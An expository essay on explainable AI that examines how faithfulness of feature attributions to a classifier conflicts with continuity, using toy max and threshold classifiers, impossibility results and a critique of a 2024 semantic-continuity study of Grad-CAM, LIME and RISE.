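# When a correct explanation fails continuity: faithfulness to a classifier against smooth change in its explanations

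## What correctness and continuity ask of an explanation

Explainable AI develops methods for showing how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Much of the work concerns classifiers, which are trained models that assign an input, such as a photograph, to a class. A classifier usually also reports a confidence, which is the probability it gives to that class. An explainer takes a classifier and one input and returns an explanation of the output. The most common form of explanation is an attribution, which scores each feature of the input for its part in the output. For an image, the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and the scores are laid over the picture as shading to make a heatmap.

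Researchers want explanations to be correct (true to what the classifier does) and continuous (similar for similar inputs). An explanation can often be both, but not always. Suppose a pair of glasses gradually appears on a computer-generated face over twenty images. A classifier that detects glasses gives the first eight images a confidence of about 0.05 for "with glasses". At the ninth image, the confidence jumps to 0.95 and stays there. The heatmap that explains the classifier's output also changes abruptly at the ninth image, from a faint scatter over the whole face to a dark band across the eyes. A person looking through the series notices nothing special about that image. The heatmap therefore fails continuity, but its abrupt change may still be correct, because the classifier's output changed abruptly too.

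A series like this is a semantic path, which is a sequence of inputs in which one human concept, here the presence of glasses, changes gradually. *Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (Huang, Mezzi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on such faces, but the figures above are only an illustration.

### How four explainers make a heatmap

Grad-CAM builds its explanation from the feature maps in an image classifier's last convolutional layer. Each map is a small grid that records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute how fast the class score changes as each cell of each map changes, then average those rates over each map to get its weight. They add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in some of the networks they used.

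LIME explains a classifier's output without access to its internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), grey out random selections of them and record the classifier's output for each altered copy. They then fit a linear model to these outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily and allowing the model only a fixed number of superpixels. The model's weights are the attribution. The limit affects continuity because, if it is ten, a superpixel that slips from tenth place to eleventh drops out of the explanation.

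RISE (Petsiuk et al., 2018) also alters the input and records the output. It makes thousands of copies of the image, each covered by a random mask. The mask is a coarse grid with some cells missing, enlarged to the size of the image and shifted at random. *Explaining by Removing*, a 2020 survey of such methods, shows that, if one ignores the soft edges of the masks, a pixel's score is the classifier's average output over the masks that keep that pixel. RISE scores are therefore on the same scale as the output. If the output for every masked copy rose by 0.3, every pixel's score would rise by 0.3, and the heatmap would change even though the differences between pixels stayed the same.

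Like LIME, KernelSHAP switches features off and fits a weighted linear model, but it chooses the weights so that the model's coefficients approximate Shapley values. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. The coefficients add up to the classifier's output for the image minus its output for a reference input.

LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP all draw random samples, so two runs on the same image can give slightly different heatmaps. Some of the change in the heatmaps along a semantic path may therefore come from sampling noise rather than from the image or the classifier.

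### Two versions of continuity

The usual reference for what a good explanation should be is a review of 361 papers from twelve conferences. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, draw twelve properties from the literature. Correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity concern the content of an explanation; compactness, composition and confidence its presentation; context, coherence and controllability its relation to the user. ("Confidence" in that list means that the explanation carries some statement of certainty, which is a different thing from the classifier's confidence.)

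Correctness, in their definition, is how truthfully an explanation describes the classifier, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. An explanation of a bad classifier can be perfectly correct, in which case it will show the classifier's bad reasons.

The full definition of continuity rules out a large change in the explanation after a slight change to the input "for which the model response is nearly identical". The summary table shortens this to "Similar inputs should have similar explanations", which omits the condition on the model's response. The omission matters for the ninth face, where the confidence rises to 0.95 from 0.05 in the eighth image. The full definition does not apply to that step because the responses are so different, but the heatmap fails under the shorter wording.

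Other passages of the review favour the full wording. Nauta and colleagues relay the advice to check that the output has stayed the same before comparing two explanations in a continuity test. Under contrastivity, the property that explanations of different outcomes should differ, they discuss adversarial attacks, which are slight alterations of an input that change the prediction, and they expect the explanation to change too. By that standard, a heatmap that showed no abrupt change at the ninth image would be suspicious.

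Yet the slogan has also been used on its own. Huang and colleagues mention similar outputs when they introduce continuity, but their definition of semantic continuity extends the slogan to "semantically similar inputs".

A newer review, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), makes the confusion less likely. It requires similar explanations for similar things to be explained, where the thing to be explained is the classifier, the input and the class label taken together. It wants continuity because explanations could otherwise change "without reasons rooted in the model's behavior". At the ninth face there is such a reason. The review puts faithfulness to the model first among its requirements and points out that continuity alone is easy to satisfy. An explainer that names the same concept for every input is perfectly continuous but almost certainly incorrect.

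This doesn't prove that the heatmap at the ninth image is correct, because it may have jumped at the right point but highlighted the wrong region. The full definition also doesn't remove every possible conflict, because its condition covers only the classifier's response, not how the classifier reached it. The classifier could give two neighbouring images the same confidence for quite different reasons. A correct explanation would then have to change between them, even though the definition requires it to stay nearly the same.

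### Why a sensible-looking heatmap is not enough

The person leafing through the faces expects the heatmap to settle on the glasses gradually as they appear. Nauta and colleagues call agreement with what users know and believe "coherence", and they insist on evaluating it separately from correctness. In their example, a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlights the snow scores badly against an outline of the animal, but it is correct because the classifier used the snow.

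The separation has a practical motive. A strange heatmap can come from a faulty explainer or from a faulty classifier, and looking at it does not tell the two apart. Someone who rewards explainers for sensible-looking heatmaps will prefer those that hide a classifier's bad habits. (How to assign the blame when a continuity test fails is a dispute in its own right.)

Semantic continuity falls between these properties. Its name suggests a kind of continuity, but a person, or an image generator built to match a person's judgement, decides what counts as a small step along the path. If the heatmap must change along with those steps whatever the classifier does, the test also measures much of what coherence measures, and a correct explanation of an odd classifier can fail it for the same reason the snow heatmap fails.

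### Three curves along a path

It helps to plot three quantities against the image number.

The *concept curve* shows the amount of the human concept in each image. In the glasses series, this amount is the image generator's setting, which rises in equal steps. The *confidence curve* shows the classifier's confidence in "with glasses". The *explanation curve* shows the distance between each image's heatmap and the starting image's heatmap.

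When the classifier's confidence rises in step with the concept, the explanation curve can follow both. When the confidence and concept curves differ, it cannot. In the example, the concept rises evenly while the confidence stays flat, jumps, and stays flat again. An explanation curve shaped like the confidence curve looks discontinuous to a person who is thinking of the glasses. One shaped like the concept curve changes gradually over eight images in which the classifier's output did not move, and again over the last twelve. A correct explanation could still do this, because the grounds for the output may shift while the confidence stays constant, but the gradual change needs to be justified.

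The explanation curve shows only how far each heatmap is from the first. Two heatmaps can be equally far from the first and quite different from each other, so the heatmap may still be changing where the curve is flat.

### Measuring distance and agreement

Huang and colleagues measure the distance between heatmaps in two ways. One is the mean squared deviation, which averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels. It doesn't measure how far a highlight has moved. For example, if one cell in a strip of ten has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the deviation is 0.2 whether the highlight moves to the next cell or to the far end.

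The first Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Applied to positions on the strip, it gives 1 for the short move and 9 for the long one. Applied to the list of scores without their positions, it gives 0 for both moves, because the list still holds one 1 and nine 0s. Huang and colleagues don't specify which version they used, so their Wasserstein figures call for care.

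Correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1, then measure how well two of the curves agree. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relation is to a straight line. Spearman's is Pearson's coefficient computed on the ranks of the values, so that only their order counts. Kendall's is the number of image pairs that both curves put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties.

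Some irregularities affect these coefficients much more than others. The table gives the coefficients for four made-up explanation curves over twenty images, each compared with an evenly rising concept.

| Shape of the explanation curve | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by equal steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Creeps upward, with one leap at the ninth image | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
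| Flat, one leap at the ninth image, flat again | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Rises to the fifteenth image, then falls back by the same steps | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

A sudden jump does not lower Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients as long as the curve never flattens or reverses. The coefficients measure whether the explanation keeps moving away from its starting point, which is not what most people would understand by continuity. The last two rows have nearly the same coefficients, though in one the heatmap changes once and stays changed, and in the other it moves back toward its starting point over the last five images.

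Pearson's coefficient also depends on which curve the explanation is compared with. The heatmap in the opening example, which is flat except where it jumps, has a correlation of 0.85 with the concept and 1 with the classifier's confidence, which has the same shape.

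## Two constructed classifiers, and what can be proved about them

The two classifiers in this section are made up and have only two input features, so anyone can work out their outputs and attributions by hand. This avoids two problems with real image classifiers, where nobody knows the correct heatmap in advance and the explainer's sampling noise gets mixed in with the change under study.

Both classifiers take as input a face on which spectacles gradually appear. Feature x1 equals t, the share of the spectacle frame that has appeared, and rises from 0 to 1. Feature x2 represents a dark brow and stays at 0.6.

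### A gradient that flips while the output barely moves

The *max classifier* takes any dark line near the eyes for a frame. Its confidence in "with glasses" is the larger of the two features:

f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2)

When t is below 0.6, the brow keeps the confidence at 0.6, and above that point the confidence equals t. The confidence never jumps, and between t = 0.59 and t = 0.61 it rises only from 0.60 to 0.61.

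The simplest attribution is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes on its own. At t = 0.59, slightly more frame wouldn't change the output, while darkening the brow slightly would raise it by the same amount, so the gradient is (0, 1). At t = 0.61 it is (1, 0), and at exactly 0.6 it doesn't exist. Between 0.59 and 0.61, all the credit moves from the brow to the frame, though the output changes by only 0.01.

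Shapley values behave differently. Take (0, 0), a face with neither frame nor brow, as the reference input, and switch the features on one at a time. If the frame comes first, it raises the output from 0 to t. If it comes second, the brow has already brought the output to 0.6, and the frame adds max(t, 0.6) − 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values:

frame: ½ · t + ½ · (max(t, 0.6) − 0.6)

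brow: ½ · 0.6 + ½ · (max(t, 0.6) − t)

At t = 0.59 the frame gets 0.295 + 0 = 0.295 and the brow gets 0.30 + 0.005 = 0.305. At t = 0.61 the frame gets 0.305 + 0.005 = 0.31 and the brow gets 0.30 + 0 = 0.30, so the attribution has hardly changed.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial that uses the same max function as an example, gives a way to measure the contrast. The measure is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation (the sum of the absolute changes in the scores) to the distance between the two inputs. For the gradient, the ratio between t = 0.59 and t = 0.61 is 2/0.02 = 100. Between 0.5999 and 0.6001 it is 10,000, and it grows without limit as the step shrinks. For the Shapley values, the ratio is 1 between any two images in the series.

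The Shapley values change continuously with the input if the classifier's output does. Each one is a weighted average of differences between outputs, for inputs in which some features have their present values and the rest have their reference values. If all of those outputs change continuously, so does the weighted average of their differences.

The heatmap at the ninth face didn't violate the full definition of continuity, but the gradient here does, because the responses 0.60 and 0.61 are nearly identical. Whether correctness and continuity conflict here depends on which attribution is correct, and both correctly answer different questions. The gradient gives the effect of a small change to the face as it is, while the Shapley values give the average effect of adding a feature that was absent. At t = 0.59, increasing the frame slightly would have no effect, but the frame would still keep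 the output at 0.59 if the brow were removed.

The Shapley values also behave oddly. From t = 0 to t = 0.6, the confidence stays constant, but the scores drift from (0, 0.60) to (0.30, 0.30), following the human concept. The drift has a justification, since the frame becomes a better substitute for the brow as t increases. But the frame's rising score does not mean that the frame is raising the confidence.

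### Three more ways to share the credit

The Shapley scores add up to 0.60 and 0.61, which are the outputs. Attributions have the *sum-to-output property* if their scores always add up to the output minus the output at the reference input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call this property completeness in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and prove that their method, integrated gradients, has it. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature.

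On the line from (0, 0) to (0.59, 0.60), the brow value is larger than the frame value at every point, so the gradient stays at (0, 1) and the attribution is (0, 0.60). On the line to (0.61, 0.60), the frame value is larger, and the attribution is (0.61, 0). Integrated gradients therefore jump as the plain gradient does, even though they sum to the output like the smooth Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed the same disagreement between the two methods for the smaller of two features, min(x1, x2), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues found it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

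A quantity is Lipschitz continuous if it never changes by more than some fixed multiple of the change in the input. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that integrated gradients can fail to be Lipschitz when the network contains a max function or a ReLU (a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise). It also shows that if the network's gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, and no partial derivative exceeds M in size, then a feature's score changes by at most M + rL/2 per unit change in the input, where r is the feature's range.

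If we replace the max with a rounded version, 0.01 · ln(e^(100·x1) + e^(100·x2)), M is 1 and L is 50, so the bound is 26 for features that run from 0 to 1. The integrated gradients now go from about (0.22, 0.37) at t = 0.59 to (0.38, 0.23) at t = 0.61, so the frame's attribution changes at a rate of nearly 8. The attribution no longer jumps, but it still changes many times faster than the output, and the bound allows this. Lundstrom and colleagues think it reasonable that more sensitive models should get more sensitive attributions, but the max classifier's gradient changes quickly even though its output isn't very sensitive.

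Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends dividing the shares in proportion to the positive contributions, and shows that the resulting explanations change smoothly on the max function. The tutorial builds this function from three hidden units, max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x1) and max(0, x1 + x2), each with weight 0.5. Applying the rule to this network gives exactly the Shapley values, (0.295, 0.305) and then (0.31, 0.30).

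But the same function can also be written as x2 + max(0, x1 − x2), which needs only two hidden units when the features are non-negative. On that network the same rule gives (0, 0.60) and then (0.01, 0.60). The attributions again change smoothly, but nearly all of the attribution still goes to the brow. Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP because it can give different attributions for two networks that have the same output for every input.

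The tutorial also has a rule for max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several values. An older rule gave all the relevance to that value. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* prefers to split the relevance in proportion to the values, for the sake of explanation continuity. On the max classifier, treated as a single pooling unit, this changes the attribution from (0.297, 0.303) to (0.308, 0.302). The proportional split favours continuity, since the layer still passes on only one of the two values.

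The effect also occurs in a trained network. In an experiment from the same tutorial, a handwritten "2" moves from left to right across the network's field of view. The output varies little. The gradient-based scores, summed over each quarter of the image, vary strongly, while those from LRP are reasonably continuous.

### A theory in which only the gradient is faithful

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, come down on the side of the gradient. They propose two definitions for features that vary continuously. An attribution is *locally qualitatively faithful* if its signs are right: where a feature has a positive score, a small enough increase in the feature raises the confidence and a small enough decrease lowers it, and the other way round for a negative score. It is *locally quantitatively faithful* if its scores also predict the size of the change. For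 a change h in the input, with s1, s2 and so on for the scores, this means

f(x + h) = f(x) + h1·s1 + h2·s2 + … + e(h),

where the error e(h) shrinks faster than h, so that e(h)/‖h‖ goes to 0 as h goes to 0.

The main result is that for a differentiable classifier, the gradient is the only attribution that is locally quantitatively faithful. The gradient g satisfies the equation by the definition of differentiability. If another attribution s also satisfied it, we could change only feature i by an amount h and subtract the equation for g from the equation for s. This leaves h·(si − gi) equal to the difference of two errors that both shrink faster than h. After dividing by h, the right-hand side goes to 0 as h shrinks, but the left-hand side, si − gi, doesn't depend on h, so si = gi.

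The proof is short because this notion of faithfulness is the definition of a derivative. The gradient is the right choice if scores are meant to predict the effect of small changes, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer that aim to another. Potyka and colleagues concede that what scores should represent is "a philosophical question".

Their definitions apply to the max classifier at every t except 0.6, where it isn't differentiable. At t = 0.59, the Shapley value of the frame is 0.295. Under the qualitative definition, adding a little more frame should then raise the confidence, but it doesn't, so the Shapley values fail even this weaker definition. The gradient satisfies both definitions on either side of its flip at 0.6. Correctness and continuity therefore conflict under this theory, but not for someone who takes the Shapley values as correct.

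Potyka and colleagues observe that most complaints about unstable gradients come from discrete data, such as words or whole-number pixel values, where a neural network can behave discontinuously from one input to the next. They argue that a faithful explanation should reflect this discontinuity if it is meant to explain what the model does rather than what the user expects, and that one should ask for stable scores only when the model is stable. They make this argument while discussing earlier work and don't prove it as a theorem. Their theorems cover only differentiable classifiers. The max classifier also shows that gradients can be unstable even when the output is stable.

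Another notion of correctness can conflict with continuity even when the output and its gradient are both smooth. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) considers attributions that must show a person how to get a better outcome, and proves that they cannot always be continuous, even for quadratic functions. Suppose the output is x², where x is the only feature, and somebody needs an output of at least 0.25 but can change x by at most 0.5. At x = −0.1 they have to decrease x, and at x = 0.1 they have to increase it. A continuous score would have to go from negative to positive, so it would be zero somewhere in between and give no direction there, even though a sufficient change is available. The gradient, 2x, is continuous but fails in this way at x = 0. Linear functions don't have this problem because the better direction is the same everywhere.

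### A classifier with a threshold

The *threshold classifier* ignores the brow. It outputs 1 when x1 is at least 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its output goes from 0 to 1 between t = 0.59 and t = 0.61.

Any attribution with the sum-to-output property and a fixed reference input must jump with it. Write a(x) for the attribution at input x and a(x′) for the attribution at a neighbouring input. When the two sums are subtracted, the output at the reference input cancels, which leaves

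Σ (ai(x) − ai(x′)) = f(x) − f(x′).

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

Σ |ai(x) − ai(x′)| ≥ |f(x) − f(x′)|.

The right-hand side is 1 across the threshold, so the scores must change by at least 1 in total, however small the step. This holds for any explainer whose scores add up.

The table sets the two classifiers side by side. Each pair gives the frame's score and then the brow's.

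| Attribution | Max, t = 0.59 | Max, t = 0.61 | Threshold, t = 0.59 | Threshold, t = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0.60) | (0.61, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley values | (0.295, 0.305) | (0.31, 0.30) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The max classifier has a continuous output, and its gradient jumps but its Shapley values don't. On the threshold classifier, the Shapley values jump with the output while the gradient stays at zero. A continuity test would give the gradient a perfect score on the threshold classifier, although a user would learn nothing from it about the one place where the output changes.

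This is a difficulty for the 2022 theory. The classifier is flat on either side of the threshold, so the gradient (0, 0) is locally quantitatively faithful at both inputs. But it doesn't reflect the discontinuity, which Potyka and colleagues say a faithful method should do. Sundararajan and colleagues reject the plain gradient on related grounds. If an input differs from the reference in only one feature and the outputs differ, they require a non-zero score for that feature. With t = 0.8 and a reference with the same brow but no frame, the outputs are 1 and 0, but the gradient still gives the frame a score of zero.

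Integrated gradients also stay at zero on the threshold classifier, so they lose the sum-to-output property. The proof of that property assumes a continuous function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives two sufficient conditions: the function has continuous derivatives everywhere, or it is Lipschitz and differentiable at almost every point of each line between a reference and an input. The threshold classifier meets neither. The max classifier fails the second at exactly t = 0.6, where the whole line from the reference runs along the crease where the two features are equal.

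### An impossibility theorem and its premise

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, prove a more general result, which covers explanations whose scores don't add up to anything. Let E(x) be the explanation at input x and d a distance between explanations. Their stability axiom requires that near x, the explanation changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. To exclude constant explanations, they add a condition that they call local faithfulness. There must be a constant c > 0 such that for every x′ in some neighbourhood of x,

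d(E(x), E(x′)) ≥ c · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

The theorem is that if the classifier is discontinuous at x, no explanation that is locally faithful at x can be stable at x.

Because f is discontinuous at x, there is some η > 0 and a sequence of inputs approaching x whose outputs all differ from f(x) by at least η. Once these inputs are inside the neighbourhood, local faithfulness keeps their explanations at least c·η away from E(x). Stability would require that distance to shrink to zero as the inputs approach x, so E cannot be both locally faithful and stable.

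The threshold classifier is discontinuous at t = 0.6, where its output is 1. At 0.59, 0.599 and 0.5999 the output is 0, so η is 1, and the explanation at each of these points is at least c away from the explanation at 0.6. For this classifier, the theorem applies only at t = 0.6. Around t = 0.59 the output is constant for a distance of 0.01 in either direction, and an explanation can be both faithful and stable there. Sengupta and colleagues don't claim that reliable explanations are impossible in general. The remedies they list include smoothing the model and measuring stability only away from its discontinuities. Along a semantic path, the second remedy would leave out the step that crosses the threshold, much as the full definition of continuity does.

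Taken literally, the theorem rarely applies to a neural network's confidence, because networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling are continuous everywhere, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out. The class label jumps when the confidence crosses a cut-off, but most explainers work on the confidence. The important case in practice is a classifier that is continuous but very steep.

The same inequality covers that case. If two inputs lie a distance s apart and their outputs differ by D, local faithfulness requires their explanations to be at least c·D apart, so the explanation changes at an average rate of at least c·D/s. If the threshold is replaced by a ramp that rises from 0 at t = 0.59 to 1 at t = 0.61, D/s is 50 across the ramp, and any limit on how fast the explanation may change must be at least 50c. A faithful explanation can then satisfy the stability axiom, because the axiom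 allows any finite multiple. It will still fail a test that sets a multiple below 50c in advance, and a test that compares images 0.02 apart cannot distinguish the ramp from the jump.

Sengupta and colleagues also prove a bound in the opposite direction. If the output changes by at most A per unit of input, and the explanation by at most B per unit of output, then the explanation changes by at most A·B per unit of input. The proof assumes that the explanation depends only on the output, so it doesn't guarantee that a gently changing classifier gets gently changing explanations. The max classifier violates this assumption under both notions of correctness, because its gradient flips with almost no change in the output and its Shapley values drift even when the output is constant.

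The weak point of the impossibility theorem is its premise, local faithfulness, which is stricter than Sengupta and colleagues suggest. They describe it as a mild condition that only rules out explanations which stay nearly the same through large changes in output. But the linear model f = 0.7·x1 + 0.3·x2 has the gradient (0.7, 0.3) at every input. If x1 goes from 0.2 to 0.8 while x2 stays at 0.6, the output rises from 0.32 to 0.74 and the gradient doesn't change. The left-hand side of the inequality is 0, so no positive c satisfies it, even for small steps. The gradient of a linear model is therefore unfaithful by the 2026 condition, although it is the only quantitatively faithful attribution by the 2022 definitions.

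The 2022 definitions are better for explaining how the model works, because the two weights describe a linear model completely. But the weights don't measure how much each feature contributed to a particular output, which changes from the first input to the second. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (0.14, 0.18) for the first and (0.56, 0.18) for the second, and each pair adds up to the model's output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) proves that for a linear model with reference input 0, these products are exactly the Shapley values.

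The difference between weights and contributions probably also explains much of a result in the 2022 paper. Potyka and colleagues trained logistic regression models on data about diabetes, banknotes and breast cancer, and compared how each explainer ranked the features with how the model's weights ranked them. The gradient had a Spearman correlation of 1 with the weights on all three datasets, and LIME had at least 0.976. KernelSHAP had 0.17, −0.07 and 0.27, so they conclude that it doesn't capture the classifier's behaviour at all. But Shapley values needn't rank features as the weights do. In the linear model above, the exact Shapley values for the input (0.1, 0.9) are (0.07, 0.27), which rank the features in the opposite order to the weights.

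The theorem requires no separate assumption about faithfulness for attributions with the sum-to-output property, because they already satisfy the local faithfulness condition. If d is the sum of the absolute differences between scores, the inequality derived for the threshold classifier is this condition with c = 1. It holds for any two inputs, as long as the reference input stays the same.

With other distances the guarantee weakens or disappears. The rank correlation between two heatmaps stays the same if every score in one of them doubles, so the output can double without any measured change in the explanation. If d is the straight-line distance, c falls to 1/√n for n features, because the change can spread over all of them. The mean squared deviation weakens the guarantee further. When the output jumps by 1, the deviation has to be at least 1/n², which is 0.25 for two features but about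 0.0000000004 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A heatmap of that size can therefore jump exactly as the sum-to-output property requires and still look continuous by this measure.

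## Circles and triangles: a test that assumes the classifier follows the concept

The idea of semantic continuity comes from a week-long workshop that the Dutch Research Council (NWO) organised in January 2024. The Netherlands eScience Center brought a case titled "Do machines learn non-explicit semantics?" According to the Lorentz Center, which hosted the workshop, the case's first goal was to define semantic continuity. During the week, the team tried Grad-CAM on images and RISE on a text sentiment classifier. Huang and colleagues published the work on images later that year.

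The workshop report, NWO's *ICT with Industry 2024* (2024), requires similar explanations for semantically similar inputs only "given that the AI model gives similar predictions". The full definition of continuity has much the same condition, but the paper's formal definition of semantic continuity omits it.

### Definition 1

Let x0 be the starting image and xi the image after a change of size θi, such as a rotation by θi degrees. M is the classifier, E the explainer and D a distance between explanations. In the preprint, Definition 1 reads

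θj − θ0 > θi − θ0 ⇒ D(E(M(xj)), E(M(x0))) > D(E(M(xi)), E(M(xj)))

for all sizes of change i and j. On the left of the second inequality is the distance from explanation j to the starting explanation. On the right is the distance between explanations i and j, which is almost certainly a misprint. If image i is the starting image itself, the inequality requires the distance from j to 0 to be larger than the distance from 0 to j, and no ordinary distance can satisfy that.

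The right-hand side should presumably be D(E(M(xi)), E(M(x0))), which matches the hypothesis Huang and colleagues state just before, that a bigger change to the input should bring a bigger departure from the initial explanation. The correction matters when an explanation moves back toward the initial one. Suppose the second heatmap is at distance 1 from the first, and the third is at distance 0.8 from the first and 0.2 from the second. The printed inequality accepts the third heatmap because 0.8 is more than 0.2, but the corrected one rejects it because 0.8 is less than 1.

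Even when corrected, Definition 1 requires every further step to take the explanation further from the start, with no limit on how far. Ordinary continuity instead sets an upper limit on how much an explanation may change. If a classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.5, a correct explainer could return the same blank heatmap each time. Those explanations are continuous but fail Definition 1 at the first step.

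Huang and colleagues state their assumption about the classifier in the surrounding text. They assume it is a perfect predictor and is itself semantically continuous, so that its output changes steadily with the concept. This assumption is much stronger than the workshop's condition, and the first experiment depends on it.

### Three series of shapes

The classifier in that experiment is a convolutional network with two hidden layers, trained to tell triangles from circles in greyscale images. Each image has one uniform shape in the centre of a uniform background. The network classified every test image correctly.

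Huang and colleagues then made three series of images. In the first, an equilateral triangle rotates clockwise. In the second, a triangle and a circle each fade over 100 images until they are indistinguishable from the background. In the third, a circle gradually becomes a triangle. (The set-up describes this series as running from triangle to circle, but the results have it starting from the circle.) They explained the classifier's output for each image and measured how far each heatmap was from the first one.

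The table gives Kendall's coefficient between the size of the change and the distance between heatmaps. Corrected Definition 1 holds for a series exactly when this coefficient is 1, because both conditions mean that every pair of images is in the right order.

| Series | Distance | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, first 30 degrees | Mean squared deviation | 0.833 | none | 0.967 |
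| | Wasserstein | 0.383 | none | 0.733 |
| Fading contrast | Mean squared deviation | 0.887 | 0.580 | 0.999 |
| | Wasserstein | 0.788 | 0.580 | 0.926 |
| Circle to triangle | Mean squared deviation | 0.947 | 0.633 | 0.586 |
| | Wasserstein | 0.784 | 0.633 | 0.523 |

Grad-CAM scores nearly perfectly on rotation and contrast under mean squared deviation, but comes last on the shape change, the only series in which one class turns into the other. LIME has no value for rotation because its heatmap never changed. Huang and colleagues list SHAP among the explainers, but the shape tables have no results for it.

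The rotation figures probably rest on very few images. Without ties, Kendall's coefficient can take only certain values for a given number of images. All four rotation values are possible with 16 images, which would be one every two degrees, but 0.967 is impossible with 30 or 31 images. Sixteen images form 120 pairs, of which Grad-CAM would have misordered two and RISE would have misordered ten.

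Huang and colleagues seem to have used a Wasserstein distance that ignores position, because LIME has identical coefficients under Wasserstein distance and mean squared deviation. They describe LIME's explanations as binary, so a pixel is either highlighted or not. The mean squared deviation between two such heatmaps is the share of pixels that differ, and a Wasserstein distance that ignores position is the difference in the share of highlighted pixels. The two are equal whenever one highlighted area contains the other, which would explain the identical coefficients. It is hard to see why a distance that took account of position would match so exactly.

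If the Wasserstein distances do not depend on position, the results for rotation mean little, because the distance would stay near zero for a heatmap that turned exactly with the triangle. This may be why RISE falls from 0.833 to 0.383 on the rotation series.

### What perfect test accuracy leaves open

Huang and colleagues say Grad-CAM scores low on the shape change because its first few heatmaps are empty and the distance drops slightly towards the end. Whether the empty heatmaps count against Grad-CAM depends on how the classifier responded to those images, but the paper doesn't report the classifier's confidence for any of the in-between shapes.

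The 100% accuracy shows only that the network labels finished circles and finished triangles correctly, so it can't fill this gap. Suppose the network's confidence in "triangle" is 0.01 for the circle and 0.99 for the triangle. Between them, it could rise evenly, jump at the tenth image or the ninetieth, or go up and down several times, and the accuracy would still be 100%. Training on finished shapes doesn't determine the confidence for the images in between either, because it gives the network no correct answer for a circle with slight corners.

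An empty heatmap could be correct in at least two cases. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so it shows only regions that count in favour of a class. If the heatmaps explain "triangle", an almost perfect circle may contain no such regions. If they explain "circle", the network may have learned to detect corners and to output "circle" when it finds none. No region would then count in favour of "circle", so the heatmap would again be empty.

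The heatmap could also be empty because Grad-CAM failed. Grad-CAM relies on how fast the class score changes. If that score is a confidence very close to 0 or 1, its rate of change can be almost zero even though the network is using the outline of the shape. The gradient had the same weakness on the threshold classifier.

A plot of the confidence along the series would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because flat confidence over the first few images is compatible with both the correct report and the failure. One would also need to check the score before the network compresses it into the range from 0 to 1, or cover parts of the circle and see whether the output changes.

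But the empty heatmaps can't account for much of the low coefficient. If the first five heatmaps in a series of 100 images are empty and the distance then rises at every step, Kendall's coefficient, corrected for ties, is still 0.999. About 80 heatmaps would have to be empty to bring it down to 0.586.

Even a slight drop near the end could lower Kendall's coefficient far more, because the coefficient depends only on the order of the distances. If the distance rose until image 55 and then fell by imperceptible steps, without returning to its level at image 54, the coefficient would be 0.58. This curve is made up, but it shows how a nearly constant heatmap can get such a score. If the classifier's confidence in the triangle class had already reached its maximum by image 55, we would expect a correct explainer to produce a nearly constant heatmap from then on.

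A further problem arises if the starting heatmap is one of the empty ones. The mean squared deviation from an empty heatmap is the average of the squared scores in the later heatmap. The explanation curve then measures how strong the shading is, and doesn't change if the shading moves to another part of the picture.

RISE's higher Kendall coefficient on the same series, 0.947, doesn't show that RISE was the more correct explainer, since its scores can all rise together with the classifier's output. The figure may also be a copying error. The same table gives 0.947 for RISE's Spearman coefficient, and everywhere else in the shape tables Spearman's coefficient is higher than Kendall's, although the two can be equal.

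### Rotation does not change the concept

A triangle remains a triangle when it turns, and Huang and colleagues list rotation and contrast changes among the transformations that do not alter an image's meaning. Their slogan is that semantically similar inputs should have similar explanations, so the explanation of a rotated triangle should stay much the same. Definition 1 instead requires the explanation to become more and more different as the triangle turns.

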